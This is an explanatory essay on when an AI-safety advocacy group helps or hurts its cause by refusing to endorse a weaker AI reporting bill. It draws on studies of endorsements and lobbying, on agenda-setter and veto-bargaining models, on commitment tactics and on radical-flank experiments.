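# When refusing to endorse a weaker safety proposal helps or hurts the cause

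## What it means to withhold support

Legislators often ask campaigners who want a strong law to publicly support a weaker one, and some campaigners decline because they want more. Advocates have disagreed about whether this is wise in climate policy, arms control and, more recently, AI policy. A better law has sometimes followed a refusal, but in other cases no law passed.

Suppose a safety group wants binding limits on AI, in the form of a law that forbids companies to train or release systems above a set level of danger. A senator has drafted a bill that only requires companies to report their safety tests to a government office, and the senator's staff ask whether they may list the group as a supporter. The group believes that reporting is better than nothing but falls far short of what the danger calls for. Given the group's goal, the reporting bill is the weaker proposal and binding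 limits the stronger one. *Rejecting Compromise*, by the political scientists Anderson, Butler and Harbridge-Yong, calls such an offer a half-loaf compromise, meaning one that moves policy closer to what a person wants without going all the way. In its surveys of American state legislators and city officials, between 13% and 23% turned down offers of this kind. Unlike those officials, an advocacy group has no vote, only its name and its effort, which it can use in five ways.

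### Five responses

A group can endorse the bill. In *Cue-Taking in Congress*, Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig (2019) studied the effect of endorsements using about 94,000 letters that members of the US House of Representatives sent one another between 1999 and 2010. They took the 6,633 bills that the letters promoted, noted which interest groups the letters listed as supporters, and scored each group by its ties to other well-connected groups. They predicted 33 cosponsors, the members who formally add their names to a bill, for a typical bill without a well-connected endorser, and 51 for a bill endorsed by one of the best-connected groups, such as Planned Parenthood. They detected no direct effect of that single endorsement on whether the bill passed the House. Having more endorsing groups raised the predicted chance of passage only slightly, from 9% with no groups to 10% with ten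 and 20% with seventy-five. Even these figures may overstate the effect of endorsements, since groups may prefer to back bills that already look likely to pass.

The safety group's name might bring the reporting bill some early cosponsors but would do little for it later. Endorsing the bill would also use up some of the group's standing. As Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues point out, groups ration their endorsements because a busy legislator learns nothing from a name that appears on every bill.

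The group can also endorse the bill while calling it inadequate. The Association of California School Administrators has a similar position, "Support & Seek Amendments", listed in its *Legislative Policy Committee Positions* (2010), under which it backs a bill and keeps trying to improve it. This gives the bill nearly all the help of a plain endorsement and puts the group's criticism on the record. But the criticism may not reach anyone. *Letters of Support and Opposition*, a California Senate committee's rules for outside groups, requires a letter to state plain support or plain opposition before staff will list it in their analysis of the bill, so a group that wants to be listed has to leave its reservations out of its stated position.

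A group that stays silent on a bill withholds its name and remains free to take a position later, but the sponsor learns very little from the silence. ACSA, for example, uses "Watch" when it has no position yet but staff are following the amendments, and "Disapprove" when it opposes a bill but not strongly enough to spend time on it. Both are distinct from "Neutral". An outsider who hears nothing cannot tell which of these positions a group holds, or whether it has read the bill at all.

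Publishing minimum terms removes that ambiguity. The group lists the conditions a bill must meet to earn its support, which campaigners often call red lines, and the sponsor can decide whether to meet them. In August 2026, a coalition of organizations told California legislators that it was moving to a neutral position on AB 1666 because new amendments had removed provisions on material preferences, according to NSSGA's *Coalition Letter to California State Assembly on AB 1666* (2026). The amendments won the coalition's neutrality but not its support. Publishing terms also puts a group's credibility at risk. If it later endorses a bill that doesn't meet them, legislators will take its next set less seriously, and if the bill passes without its endorsement, they learn that they didn't need it. At least in California, a group also has to get its terms to legislators outside the official route,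 because another committee's rules, the California Senate's *Position Letters*, explicitly exclude letters marked "Support if Amended" or "Oppose Unless Amended" from the analysis.

Last, the group can oppose the bill and lobby for its defeat. This hurts the bill's chances the most. It can also alienate the sponsor and the allied groups that endorsed the bill, who will see the group working alongside companies that want no law at all.

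### Why withholding differs from opposing

Withholding endorsement means declining to support a proposal publicly, while opposing it means working or voting for its defeat. People tend to confuse the two during a campaign, and may accuse a group that declines to endorse of "killing the bill". The evidence on lobbying gives some reason to distinguish them. In *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, Butler and Miller (2022) used records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, where organized interests declare their positions on particular bills. Those positions predicted what happened to the bills, and opposition was a stronger predictor than support. Lobbying was strongly associated with whether a bill reached the agenda, but did not seem to work by winning over the committee members who handled it.

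A missing endorsement appears to have a much smaller effect. By the congressional figures above, taking one name off a list of ten would lower the predicted chance of passage by about a tenth of a percentage point. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different legislatures and neither is an experiment, but the difference between the effects is large.

Withholding support has much the same effect as opposing a proposal when the group is pivotal, meaning that its support or refusal changes whether the proposal passes. The political scientist Krehbiel argues in *Pivotal Politics* that the deciding vote in Washington is usually the one that ends a Senate filibuster, which normally takes 60 of 100 members, or overrides a presidential veto, which takes two thirds of each chamber, rather than the one that completes a simple majority. An outside group has no vote, so it can be pivotal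 only when a legislator with a deciding vote won't act without its support. If the sixtieth senator has said that she will follow a safety group's position on AI, the group's silence may be enough to defeat an AI reporting bill, and the group is then responsible for what happens next.

On most bills, a group's refusal to endorse leaves the bill about as likely to pass as before and mainly affects the debate around it. The refusal gives reporters someone to quote who thinks the bill is too weak, shows legislators that some constituents want more, and gives the group's own members a reason to keep pushing. Whether this helps or harms the stronger proposal depends on how it affects opinion and attention, which vote counts don't measure.

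### What the choice turns on

For a pivotal group, much depends on the fallback, which is what remains in force if the proposal fails. This is usually the status quo, which changes over time. The political theorists Gutmann and Thompson count the results of political inaction as part of it. In their example, the 2011 fight over the US debt limit, rejecting a compromise would not have left the economy as it was. The safety group should likewise compare the reporting bill with the next several years of unreported AI development, which may look quite different from the present.

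The fallback can also be better than the proposal. In the United States this happens most often through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. A federal rule may be a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law organization, gives the Clean Water Act as an example of a floor, since it displaces weaker state pollution standards and permits stricter ones. IAPP's *Ceiling or floor?* explains that a federal privacy law written as a ceiling would invalidate every state privacy law, including those that protect people more. Supporters of ceilings answer that a patchwork of state rules is costly and companies need one standard to plan around. Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, replies that a ceiling puts every decision in one institution at one moment, so if its rule is poor or becomes outdated,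 nobody else can try a better one. If the reporting bill is a floor, the group can accept it and still seek binding limits from the states. If it is a ceiling and some state already has binding limits, the bill is a loss by the group's own measure, which is reason enough to refuse it.

A weak measure can crowd out a stronger one by reducing support for it or its chance of passing. Gilmour's *Strategic Disagreement* describes politicians who worry that accepting a partial measure now will make the full one harder to get later. The compromise may become a status quo that is harder to change than the old one, or legislators may be reluctant to reopen a matter they have just dealt with. But a weak measure can also make the strong one more likely. A reporting law, for example, might create an office with trained staff and a record of alarming test results, and a later bill for binding limits could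 draw on both. Either effect is plausible for the same bill, so data would help in judging which is more likely.

Refusal looks better if it can change the text, as it plausibly can before a bill is introduced. Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues describe how congressional offices that want a group's endorsement send it their draft at that stage, then either make the changes it requests or decide that the endorsement isn't worth them. A group that has already agreed to endorse the bill gives up that chance. How a group refuses also seems to matter. Conley, in *How Do Lobbyists Influence Bills in State Legislatures?*, compared two sets of television manufacturers facing state laws on electronic waste between 2004 and 2013. Companies still making televisions generally tried to kill the bills. Companies that had left the business offered to help pass them if they were modified to tie each firm's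 duties to its current market share. Legislators introduced electronic-waste bills in 25 states and passed them in 20, and 65% of the enacted laws used the market-share language. This is weak evidence for offering to support a modified bill over refusing flatly, because some legislatures may have liked the market-share rule anyway, and a safety group has less to offer a legislator than a manufacturer does.

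Whether to withhold support also depends on how long the cause can wait. Anderson and colleagues describe a bill Congress considered in 2000 to make the San Rafael Swell, a stretch of canyon country in Utah, a national conservation area. The bill would have closed the land to oil and gas exploration and shut some trails to off-road vehicles. The Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance opposed it because it did not grant full wilderness status. Sympathetic House members tried to strengthen the bill, and after they passed an amendment barring off-road vehicles from the areas under study for wilderness status, the sponsor withdrew it. For almost twenty years, the Swell had far fewer protections than the bill would have given it.

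The book presents this as a cautionary tale, and the damage to the land in the meantime supports that reading. Yet Congress did pass wilderness protection for the area in 2019. Nobody knows whether creating a conservation area in 2000 would have brought that protection sooner or removed the pressure that led to it. A safety group that expects dangerous systems within a few years could not wait that long, though a cause whose losses build up slowly might.

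Bargaining theorists have worked out formally when holding out is beneficial. Their conditions concern the consequences of refusing, but some people refuse for other reasons.

### Refusing because the statement is false

Signing a statement means asserting it. People who sign a text that they think understates a danger, or wrongly presents a remedy as sufficient, are saying something they believe is false, even if their signatures are useful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, gave this kind of reason in TIME for not signing a 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause in AI training, though he thought the pause would be better than none. A commenter on *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, later objected to drafting a statement first and then emailing researchers for signatures. The commenter argued that researchers should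 mostly say what they literally believe, and that people who do so will sign different texts from the ones that seem best for publicity.

Philosophers have asked what could justify such a refusal when it will achieve nothing. Adams (1997), in *Symbolic Value*, considers a person who refuses to give the Hitler salute. Adams does not believe the refusal would have been likely to do any good, but he admires it and asks why. Hill (2012), in *Symbolic protest and calculated silence*, likewise considers protest by someone who has no reasonable hope of ending an injustice or touching anyone's conscience. Endorsing a reporting bill is very different from giving a Nazi salute, but these cases matter here because they separate the worth of a refusal from its results.

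Gutmann and Thompson hold that compromise typically means trimming one's principles, so a group that signs only what it wholly believes could never join a legislative deal. I think this objection is stronger for bills than for open letters.

 

Endorsing a bill only has to mean that it is better than what would happen without it, so a group can honestly endorse a law it considers weak. But if a statement describes how great a danger is, a group can't honestly endorse it while believing the description is wrong. Endorsing a bill while calling it inadequate addresses most of the concern about honesty, provided that readers also see the criticism.

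### Demands, tactics and the kinds of evidence

A group can be radical in what it demands or in the tactics it uses. A group that seeks a worldwide ban on advanced AI through newspaper articles and testimony makes a radical demand by ordinary means, while one that chains itself to a company's gates to win a reporting law uses a radical tactic for a moderate demand. Researchers use the term "radical flank" for the part of a movement whose demands or tactics are more extreme than those of its mainstream, and much of their work concerns tactics such as blockades and property damage. Declining to endorse a bill is a very mild tactic, whatever the group demands, so a finding that blocked roads anger the public has little bearing on it.

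Types of evidence also differ in what they can establish. Theorists can derive the conditions under which refusal helps, but not how often real campaigns meet them. Experimenters can isolate a cause by randomly assigning people to read about different groups or proposals, though they usually measure opinion rather than whether a law passes. Field researchers observe real movements, which differ from one another in many ways besides the one under study. Case histories follow a campaign to its outcome but have no control group. The Alliance opposed the San Rafael Swell bill, for example, so no one can observe what would have happened if it had not.

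It can be hard to tell whether someone who rejects a compromise prefers it to the status quo. Anderson, Butler and Harbridge (2014), in *Legislative Holdouts*, discuss the Republicans who said in 2011 that they would reject a budget with ten dollars of spending cuts for every dollar of new taxes. They may have preferred that deal to the status quo, or they may have disliked taxes too much to prefer it. To avoid this problem, the researchers asked about 270 state legislators what gasoline tax they would choose, then offered each a proposal between that figure and the current tax. Over a quarter said they would vote against it. Few of the disputes that advocates face can be measured on a numerical scale like this one.

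## Bargaining theory: when holding out gets more

A group deciding whether to back a weak bill has to compare what would probably happen if the bill passed with what would probably happen if it failed. A stronger law may follow in either case. The group can use simple algebra to work out how much more likely the stronger law must be after a failure for it to prefer that the weak bill fail.

### The basic comparison

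Let w be the value of the weak law to the group and s the value of the strong one, and count the absence of any law as zero. If the weak law passes, the strong one later replaces it with probability r1. If the weak law fails, the strong one passes later with probability r0. The group does better when the weak law passes if

r1·s + (1 − r1)·w > r0·s

Suppose the safety group values the reporting law at 2 and binding limits at 10, and thinks binding limits have a 20% chance of passing after the reporting law does. Passing the reporting bill is then worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. If the bill fails, binding limits have a chance r0 of passing, so failure is worth 10 × r0. The group should therefore want the bill to fail only if r0 is above 36%.

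Crowding out alone therefore does not justify refusal. If binding limits have a 30% chance when the reporting law fails and a 20% chance when it passes, the law crowds them out. But passing it still has an expected value of 3.6, compared with 3 for refusing. Refusing is better only if the reporting law cuts the chance of binding limits by more than (1 − r1)·w/s, which is 16 percentage points here.

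That margin shrinks as the strong law becomes more valuable relative to the weak one. Someone who thinks binding limits would prevent a catastrophe might value them at 100 and the reporting law at 2. A cut of 1.6 points would then justify refusal. Two campaigners can agree on every political forecast and still disagree about the bill because one thinks the weak law is nearly worthless compared with the strong one.

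| What changes in the example | Value of passing the weak law | Chance of the strong law after a failure above which refusal pays |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (w = 2, s = 10, r1 = 0.2) | 3.6 | 36% |
| The weak law rules out the strong one (r1 = 0) | 2.0 | 20% |
| The strong law is likelier to follow (r1 = 0.4) | 5.2 | 52% |
| The weak law does more good (w = 5) | 6.0 | 60% |
| The weak law displaces better state laws (w = −1) | 1.2 | 12% |

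In the last row, refusal can be the better choice even if it makes binding limits less likely. Estimating r1 and r0 is the hard part in every row. Experiments on whether a weak measure lowers public support for a strong one are relevant to both estimates, though passing a law depends on more than public support.

So far the example assumes that the group decides whether the bill passes. Suppose instead that its endorsement raises the bill's chance of passing by d. The endorsement is then worth d times the difference between the two sides of the inequality, so d affects how much the choice matters but not which option is better. With r0 at 20%, an endorsement that decides the outcome is worth 1.6, while one that adds a tenth of a percentage point, about what the congressional figures suggest for a single name, is worth 0.0016.

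With stakes that small, other effects of the group's choice can easily outweigh them. For a bill with an even chance of passing, a public refusal would roughly cancel the value of the endorsement if it raised r1 by just 0.04 percentage points, perhaps by keeping reporters interested in binding limits.

### Better text and the cost of waiting

A refusal may also lead the sponsor to improve the bill. Suppose the safety group is pivotal and asks for amendments that would double the law's value from 2 to 4 without changing the 20% chance that binding limits follow. The amended bill is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2. If the sponsor refuses and the bill dies, the group gets 2, again taking r0 as 20%. Holding out beats accepting the original bill only if the sponsor is more likely than not to give way. If r0 is 30%, a 27% chance is enough, because the group loses less if the bill dies.

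A group that isn't pivotal can ask for amendments at little risk, since the bill will probably pass anyway. But that also gives the sponsor little reason to agree. Even a minor group may still win a change that takes almost nothing from the sponsor, such as a clearer definition, if it asks early.

The basic formula also leaves out time. In it, a strong law is worth 10 whether or not a weak law was in force during the wait, which for the San Rafael Swell lasted almost twenty years. If the reporting law would have done 1 unit of good in those years, refusal loses that unit and is the better choice only if the chance of binding limits after a failure exceeds 46%, instead of 36%. The loss includes only harm that the weak law would have prevented, so a group that thinks reporting would do nothing to stop a dangerous system loses little by going without it, however dangerous the wait.

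### How the fallback limits the next law

Whether a strong law can pass later depends on what legislators will accept, and they judge a proposal against what will happen if it fails. The standard model comes from work on local budgets. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) considered an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants to spend as much as possible and puts a single budget to the voters. If the voters reject it, a fallback fixed by law takes effect. In Oregon, for example, a school district's fallback was based on its spending in 1916. Because only the official, known as the agenda setter, can propose a budget, voters cannot hold out for the one they would like best.

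The same reasoning applies to the strictness of an AI law. Possible laws can be placed on a line from 0, which is no law, to 10, which is the binding limits the group wants. A committee chair who favors a strict law decides which bill gets a vote. The median legislator, whose vote completes a majority, wants a law at 3 and prefers whichever option is closer to 3. No law is in force now, so rejecting a bill would leave her 3 points from her ideal. She will therefore accept anything up to 6, and the chair proposes 6.

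Now suppose the reporting law has already passed, at 2. The fallback is only 1 away from the median's ideal of 3, so she accepts nothing above 4. In general, the ceiling is twice her ideal minus the fallback. If several years of alarming test reports move her ideal from 3 to 4, the ceiling becomes 2 × 4 − 2, which is 6 again. A weak law therefore leaves the ceiling where it would have been without the law if it moves the median's ideal by half the law's own strictness. Binding limits at 10 would still fail. They could pass once her ideal reached 5 without the reporting law, or 6 with it.

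Romer and Rosenthal write, "The worse the status quo, the greater this threat". This gives an advocate a reason to keep the status quo bad, but only if an ally will control the agenda. If the chair's own ideal is 2, he will propose 2 even if the median would accept more, so a worse status quo would not lead to a stronger proposal.

The model also assumes a single vote and a setter who knows exactly what everyone wants. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, point to the ultimatum game, a related laboratory game in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers typically offer more than theory predicts, and responders sometimes reject small offers that they should accept in theory. A real median might likewise reject a law at 6, which leaves her no better off than having no law, so the true ceiling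 is probably lower.

The model's restriction to one issue also matters. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a setter who can make a series of proposals, each adapted to whatever the last vote left in place. If the issues give her enough room to exploit differences in voters' preferences, she gets her favorite outcome whatever the initial fallback. A chair who can combine AI reporting with research money and liability rules may therefore escape the ceiling, in which case keeping the fallback bad achieves nothing.

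### When today's law is tomorrow's fallback

Advocates who want to wait for a better moment are betting on who will hold power later. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017), in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, modeled this bet by extending the agenda-setter model to two rounds, with whatever passes in the first becoming the fallback in the second. Between the rounds, an election may replace the setter or the legislator whose consent the setter needs, or both. The setter looks ahead, but in the main version of the model that legislator cares only about a bill's immediate effect. Most of the results also require setters whose views are more extreme than those of any legislator who might hold the deciding vote.

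Suppose the next election may bring in a median whose ideal is 5 on the strictness line. An allied chair could then pass a law at 10 if no law were in force, but only one at 8 if the reporting law at 2 were in place. A chair who expects to stay in charge and to gain that median may therefore prefer to pass nothing now. Buisseret and Bernhardt call this "stepping back to leap forward."

Fear of losing power can produce the same restraint. Suppose the chair passes a law at 6, and the election then brings in a hostile chair and a median whose ideal is 1. The law is so far from the new median's ideal that she would accept any replacement down to −4, which would leave people less protected than if Congress had never acted. The hostile chair could therefore displace state laws as well as repeal the federal one.

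An advocate who expects years of divided government has a good reason to accept a weak law now. If the next chair and the next median legislator will want to move the law in opposite directions, gridlock will prevent either from changing it, so whatever passes now will stay.

Stepping back now in the hope of a larger gain later requires a lot of optimism. In the model, the setter must be more likely than not to keep control of the agenda, and a friendly median must be considerably more likely than a hostile one. How much more likely depends on how far apart the players' ideals are. If the friendly median's ideal is 2 units from the present median's and the setter's is 8 units away, the friendly median must be at least twice as likely as the hostile one. The setter's chance of keeping control must also exceed a further threshold, which falls the more she cares about the future.

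The same calculation can lead opponents of reform to pass a mild law themselves if they expect a strong reform majority soon. The law makes the fallback tolerable, which limits what that majority can do. Buisseret and Bernhardt see this in the history of the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the British Parliament. A Conservative government passed the Life Peerages Act of 1958, which let people sit in the Lords without a hereditary title, and the Labour Party bitterly opposed it. Forty years later, the Conservative politician Andrew Tyrie credited the reforms of that period with protecting the chamber from those who wanted to abolish it.

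In 1969 a Labour government tried to curb the powers of the House of Lords. Labour members led by Michael Foot were part of a coalition that helped defeat the plan. Foot wanted to abolish the Lords and feared that reform would make it seem more legitimate and last longer. The Lords still exists, so his refusal did not lead to abolition, though nobody can know whether the reform would have made abolition even less likely.

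In Buisseret and Bernhardt's main American example, the grassroots coalition TheClean.org opposed the 2009 climate bill that would have created a national market in emissions permits. The coalition feared that once President Obama signed it, the public would think the problem was solved. In the terms used above, its members expected r1 to be low because voters would stop pressing for more. The case shows that campaigners do reason this way. Unlike the setter in the model, however, an outside group such as TheClean.org does not control the agenda and can only ask a friendly chair to wait.

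### Making a refusal believable

A pivotal group can win a better bill by threatening to refuse, but only if the sponsor believes the threat. Groups that want more than the sponsor have particular trouble making the threat believable. If a safety group wants a law of strength 10 but admits that a law of strength 2 is better than none, the sponsor can infer that it will accept 2 in the end.

In the full-information models that Cameron and McCarty review, Congress knows which bills the president will sign and offers the one it likes best among them, so vetoes never occur. The political scientist David Primo found that adding rounds of negotiation does not change the offer, because a president who would sign it in the last round gains nothing by refusing it earlier.

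*How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) proves a similar result in a model where a party really does prefer blocking a proposal to letting it through. No strategy can make such a party go along with an unchanged proposal forever, however patient the party is. Repetition alone neither wins concessions for a flexible party nor wears down one that prefers the fallback. Either the offer or what one side believes about the other has to change.

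The economist Thomas Schelling described how negotiators can make a threat believable by changing their own incentives. He wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $20,000 in total, so the seller can only take $16,000 or lose the sale.

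Campaigners can do something similar with their reputations. In Schelling's example, union leaders tell their members before a wage negotiation that the company can afford $2 and that anyone who settles for much less is incompetent. They can then show the company that they would lose their jobs if they accepted $1.60. A safety group does the same when it publishes minimum terms and tells its donors that anything less would be a betrayal.

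Such a commitment works only if the other side knows about it and the audience can see both the original terms and the final result, so a promise about confidential talks isn't binding. A demand is also more credible when it rests on a principle. Schelling asked why anyone should believe a firm commitment to $2.07½ when $2.02¼ would do nearly as well, whereas a formula such as profit sharing gives a negotiator a reason to hold firm. Similarly, a group that refuses any bill displacing state laws is easier to believe than one that insists on reports within 30 days instead of 35. Vague terms weaken a commitment because the sponsor can offer the group a reading under which the bill already meets them.

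The group risks committing itself to a demand the other side can't meet. Both sides may also commit at once and reach no deal, even though each would have accepted less. The outcome can be better if both already have something to protect. In *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025), two players repeatedly choose between committing to a demand and staying flexible, and the status quo changes as they go. When they start with equal shares, in some equilibria each player almost always commits to an equal split, so they lose little to conflict.

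### Refusing to build a reputation

A negotiator may also refuse an acceptable offer to look tougher than he is. Cameron and McCarty explain this by placing policies on a line, with current policy at 0 and Congress's ideal at 1. The president's ideal is either 0.25, in which case he will sign nothing above 0.5, or 0.6, in which case he would sign a bill at 1. Congress does not know which, so it may try 1 first and offer 0.5 if he vetoes that. A president whose ideal is 0.6 may therefore veto the first bill to get the second, which is closer to what he wants.

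The more flexible president prefers the bill at 1 to current policy, but he is tempted to veto it because he would like 0.5 even more. The veto helps him only because Congress thinks he might be the stubborn type. His risk is that negotiations collapse after the veto and policy stays at 0. With these numbers, he should sign if the chance of collapse is above 60% and is tempted to hold out if it is lower.

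A pivotal group that wants a stricter law can turn down a weak bill that it privately prefers to no bill, hoping the sponsor will conclude that it would rather have none. This bluff can work only if some groups really would prefer no bill. People who refuse to sign what they think is false, or who would rather keep the state laws that a bill displaces, therefore make it easier for their more flexible allies to bluff.

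Threats can backfire if the sponsor misreads them. In economist Steven Matthews's model of veto threats, Congress responds to a threat by moving its bill closer to current policy, because the presidents with most reason to threaten want less change. A president who wants even more change than Congress, whom Cameron and McCarty call accommodating, does best to say that he will sign. If he threatened a veto, Congress might think he wanted less change and weaken the bill. An advocate who objects that a bill is too weak therefore has to make very clear that they want a stronger one, and publishing their terms helps them do so. Congress also learns nothing from a threat when every type of president would gain by making it.

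Cameron argues that important bills are more likely to return after a veto, because powerful supporters keep pushing them. That makes holding out safer on a major bill than on a minor one, though he also predicts that Congress concedes less on major bills. Near the end of a session, a president has no later round of bargaining in which to use a reputation, so vetoes of important bills should become rarer. His data on presidents since the Second World War fit both the predicted concessions and the deadline effect. On these grounds, a group would do better to refuse early in the session, and on a bill that its sponsor needs to pass.

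These models concern opponents, whereas advocates often bargain with allies who also dislike the status quo but want a different reform. *Brook no compromise* (Yao 2025) models two such factions, which have to agree on a single reform. Neither knows whether the other prefers its second choice to the status quo. Each occasionally gets a chance to issue an ultimatum that permanently rules out the other's reform. Stubborn factions do so at the first opportunity, while flexible ones wait, because each day without an ultimatum from the other side makes that side look more flexible.

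A flexible faction that waits too long may have to accept the other's reform, and one that moves too soon may provoke a stubborn faction into rejecting everything. These avoidable failures are most common when the factions are evenly matched, because both then hurry to move first. Yao gives the example of the Freedom Caucus, a group of very conservative Republicans in the US House. In 2017 Republican leaders brought up a partial repeal of the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law that the whole party opposed. Caucus members, whose votes the leaders needed, called the bill "Obamacare Lite" and refused to support it, so the leaders withdrew it. Holding out got the caucus an amended bill, which the House passed that May, but repeal then failed in the Senate and the law survived.

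### Refusing before an audience

Some refusals are aimed at people outside the negotiation. Gilmour describes politicians who reject compromises partly because they worry about betraying loyal supporters or losing their advantage on an issue just before an election. These politicians benefit from the dispute itself, and would lose that benefit if a partial law passed.

Groseclose and McCarty (2000), in *The Politics of Blame*, modeled a version of this in which Congress makes the president an offer while voters watch. Congress and the president know each other's preferences, but voters are unsure about the president's. If he is more extreme than voters think, Congress can send him a bill that a moderate would sign but he will veto, and the veto damages him. Both sides lose a deal they could have made. This happens only if the president cares more about the policy than Congress does, but not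 so much more that voters can no longer learn anything reliable about him from the bill. The tactic is more attractive when voters think he is moderate, because they then learn more from a veto. *The politics of blame* (2001), the published version, tests whether a president's approval rating drops after a veto and finds support for the prediction that it does.

Cameron and McCarty also describe a later study by Gilmour, who found that newspapers had predicted most of the vetoes he examined. That favors blame over bluffing as an explanation, because a veto caused by Congress misjudging the president should be a surprise.

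A sponsor could set the same trap for a safety group. He might offer a reporting bill that sounds reasonable but includes a clause that overrides state laws, knowing that the group must refuse and that most voters will never read the clause. The group can protect itself by publishing its position on such clauses beforehand. Voters in the model learn only about the side that refuses, so the model doesn't support the hope that a refusal will expose the sponsor as weak.

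### Groups without a vote

The players in these models can block a measure themselves. That fits the Australian Greens, whose senators voted against a carbon-trading bill in 2009, much better than it fits a safety group that has only its reputation and its supporters to draw on. Such a group's threat to withhold its endorsement is easy to believe because carrying it out would do the group little harm, but it would do the sponsor little harm either. A threat to fight the bill would worry the sponsor more, but it is harder to believe from people who have said that the bill is better than nothing.

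A group escapes this problem if it controls something that is hard to replace. Buisseret and Bernhardt recount a case from Derrick Bell, a civil rights lawyer at the NAACP. Authorities in a Mississippi community had closed its segregated Black school, and residents wanted it reopened. Bell warned them that the NAACP would not support a suit that only sought to reopen the school, but would support one to desegregate the whole system. They filed one of the state's first desegregation suits. The NAACP had no vote in the matter, but it had leverage because few other lawyers in Mississippi would have taken the case. Bell later wrote about how this policy hurt local families, some of whom might have settled for better segregated schools.

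Expertise can be scarce too. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) extends the agenda-setter model to include a responder who may be unable to evaluate the policies on offer. Many legislators are in that position with an AI bill, whose effect can depend on how a regulator defines a dangerous capability. If the deciding legislator relies on a group to tell her whether the bill would work, the group is effectively pivotal. It keeps that influence only while she believes it judges bills on their merits, so if it refuses a good bill as a bluff, it could lose influence that matters more than the bill.

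Most campaigns also involve several groups, which may not agree. Suppose a sponsor needs an endorsement from just one of ten respected safety groups. If each group has an independent 90% chance of holding out, the chance that all ten do is only about 35%. The sponsor can approach them one at a time and offer each something different. A joint refusal is much more likely to hold if legislators trust only one or two groups, or if the groups have publicly agreed on terms and would be embarrassed to abandon them.

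Divisions within a group have a similar effect. When some members say publicly that they would take the weak bill, the sponsor learns that the leaders are probably bluffing. In Yao's model, a leak of this kind makes the exposed faction less likely to get the reform it wants. It also makes complete failure less likely, because the exposed faction waits longer before playing hardball and so is less likely to provoke a stubborn opponent into rejecting everything. A member who prefers the weak law to nothing may therefore do some good by speaking up, though this reduces the leaders' chance of getting more.

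Leaders can try to prevent this by stirring up their members, as Schelling's union officials did, but then they may be unable to accept a good offer when one comes. Accepting too readily can also weaken a movement. Buisseret and Bernhardt cite work by the political scientist Devashree Gupta, who argued that partial victories can do this by making the cause seem less urgent. If so, a weak law lowers r1 by affecting the group's own supporters as well as legislators, and a group that endorses one needs a way to keep its members active afterwards.

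## Experiments on radical groups and support for moderate ones

An advocacy group that refuses to endorse a bill may hope to make the rest of its movement look reasonable. If a safety group holds out for binding limits on AI, the public may see the groups that endorse the reporting bill as sensible in comparison and support them more. That would be a positive radical flank effect. The effect would be negative if people concluded that everyone who worries about AI is unreasonable.

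It is hard to tell from real movements whether radical groups help or hurt moderate ones. Researchers such as the sociologist Herbert Haines, who studied donations to civil rights groups, can show that moderates gained while radicals were active. But activists sometimes turn to extreme tactics because a moderate group is already winning over the public. Experiments avoid this problem by using random assignment.

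### Separating tactics from demands

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran the best-known experiments, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. They recruited 2,772 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read about two invented groups in the same movement. The first group had either moderate or radical demands and either moderate or radical tactics, making four versions. Everyone read the same description of the second group, which was moderate, so any difference in its ratings across the four versions came from what people had read about the first group.

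The first experiment, with 1,116 people, was about animal rights. Participants read about a group that wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to eating and using animals. Depending on the version, its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over streets and meat trucks, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. Support for a second, moderate group averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale among people who had read about the radical tactics and 5.01 among those who had read about the peaceful ones.

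The second experiment, with 1,656 people, was about climate change, and the researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. Depending on the version, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one. Its members either marched and taught, or damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Support for the moderate group averaged 73.2 out of 100 after radical tactics and 69.3 after moderate ones. Willingness to attend its events or sign its petitions averaged 53.1 after radical tactics and 48.9 after moderate ones.

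Both gains in support are small, about 0.14 standard deviations (d = 0.14), but unlikely to be due to chance. A gain of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile of support to about the 56th. The gains did not depend on whether participants were Republicans, Democrats or independents, which matters for a cause that needs votes from both parties.

Radical demands had no clear effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. They made people identify more with that group in the animal rights experiment, but not in the climate one.

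Simpson and colleagues argue that radical tactics increase support for a moderate group by making it seem less radical in comparison. In the climate experiment, people who had just read about stone-throwing rated the moderate group's tactics 14.9 out of 100 for radicalness, compared with 19.1 among those who had read about marches. Those who had read about stone-throwing also identified more with the moderate group, and people who identified more with it tended to support it more. The researchers measured perceived radicalness and identification but did not vary them separately, so some people may have identified with the group because they already supported it.

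Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that the design also favored contrast, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. If weeks separated the two descriptions, people might remember only that climate activists throw stones. Some of this guilt by association appeared even in the experiment, where radical tactics slightly lowered support for the moderate group once the researchers adjusted for how much support participants thought it had from other people.

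### How strong is the finding on demands?

A safety group that announces in a press release that it won't endorse a bill is making a radical demand by peaceful means. The closest comparison in these experiments is between people who read about a peaceful group with moderate demands and people who read about a peaceful group with radical ones. Support for the moderate group was slightly higher among those who read about radical demands, at 5.12 versus 4.90 in the first experiment and 70.2 versus 68.4 in the second.

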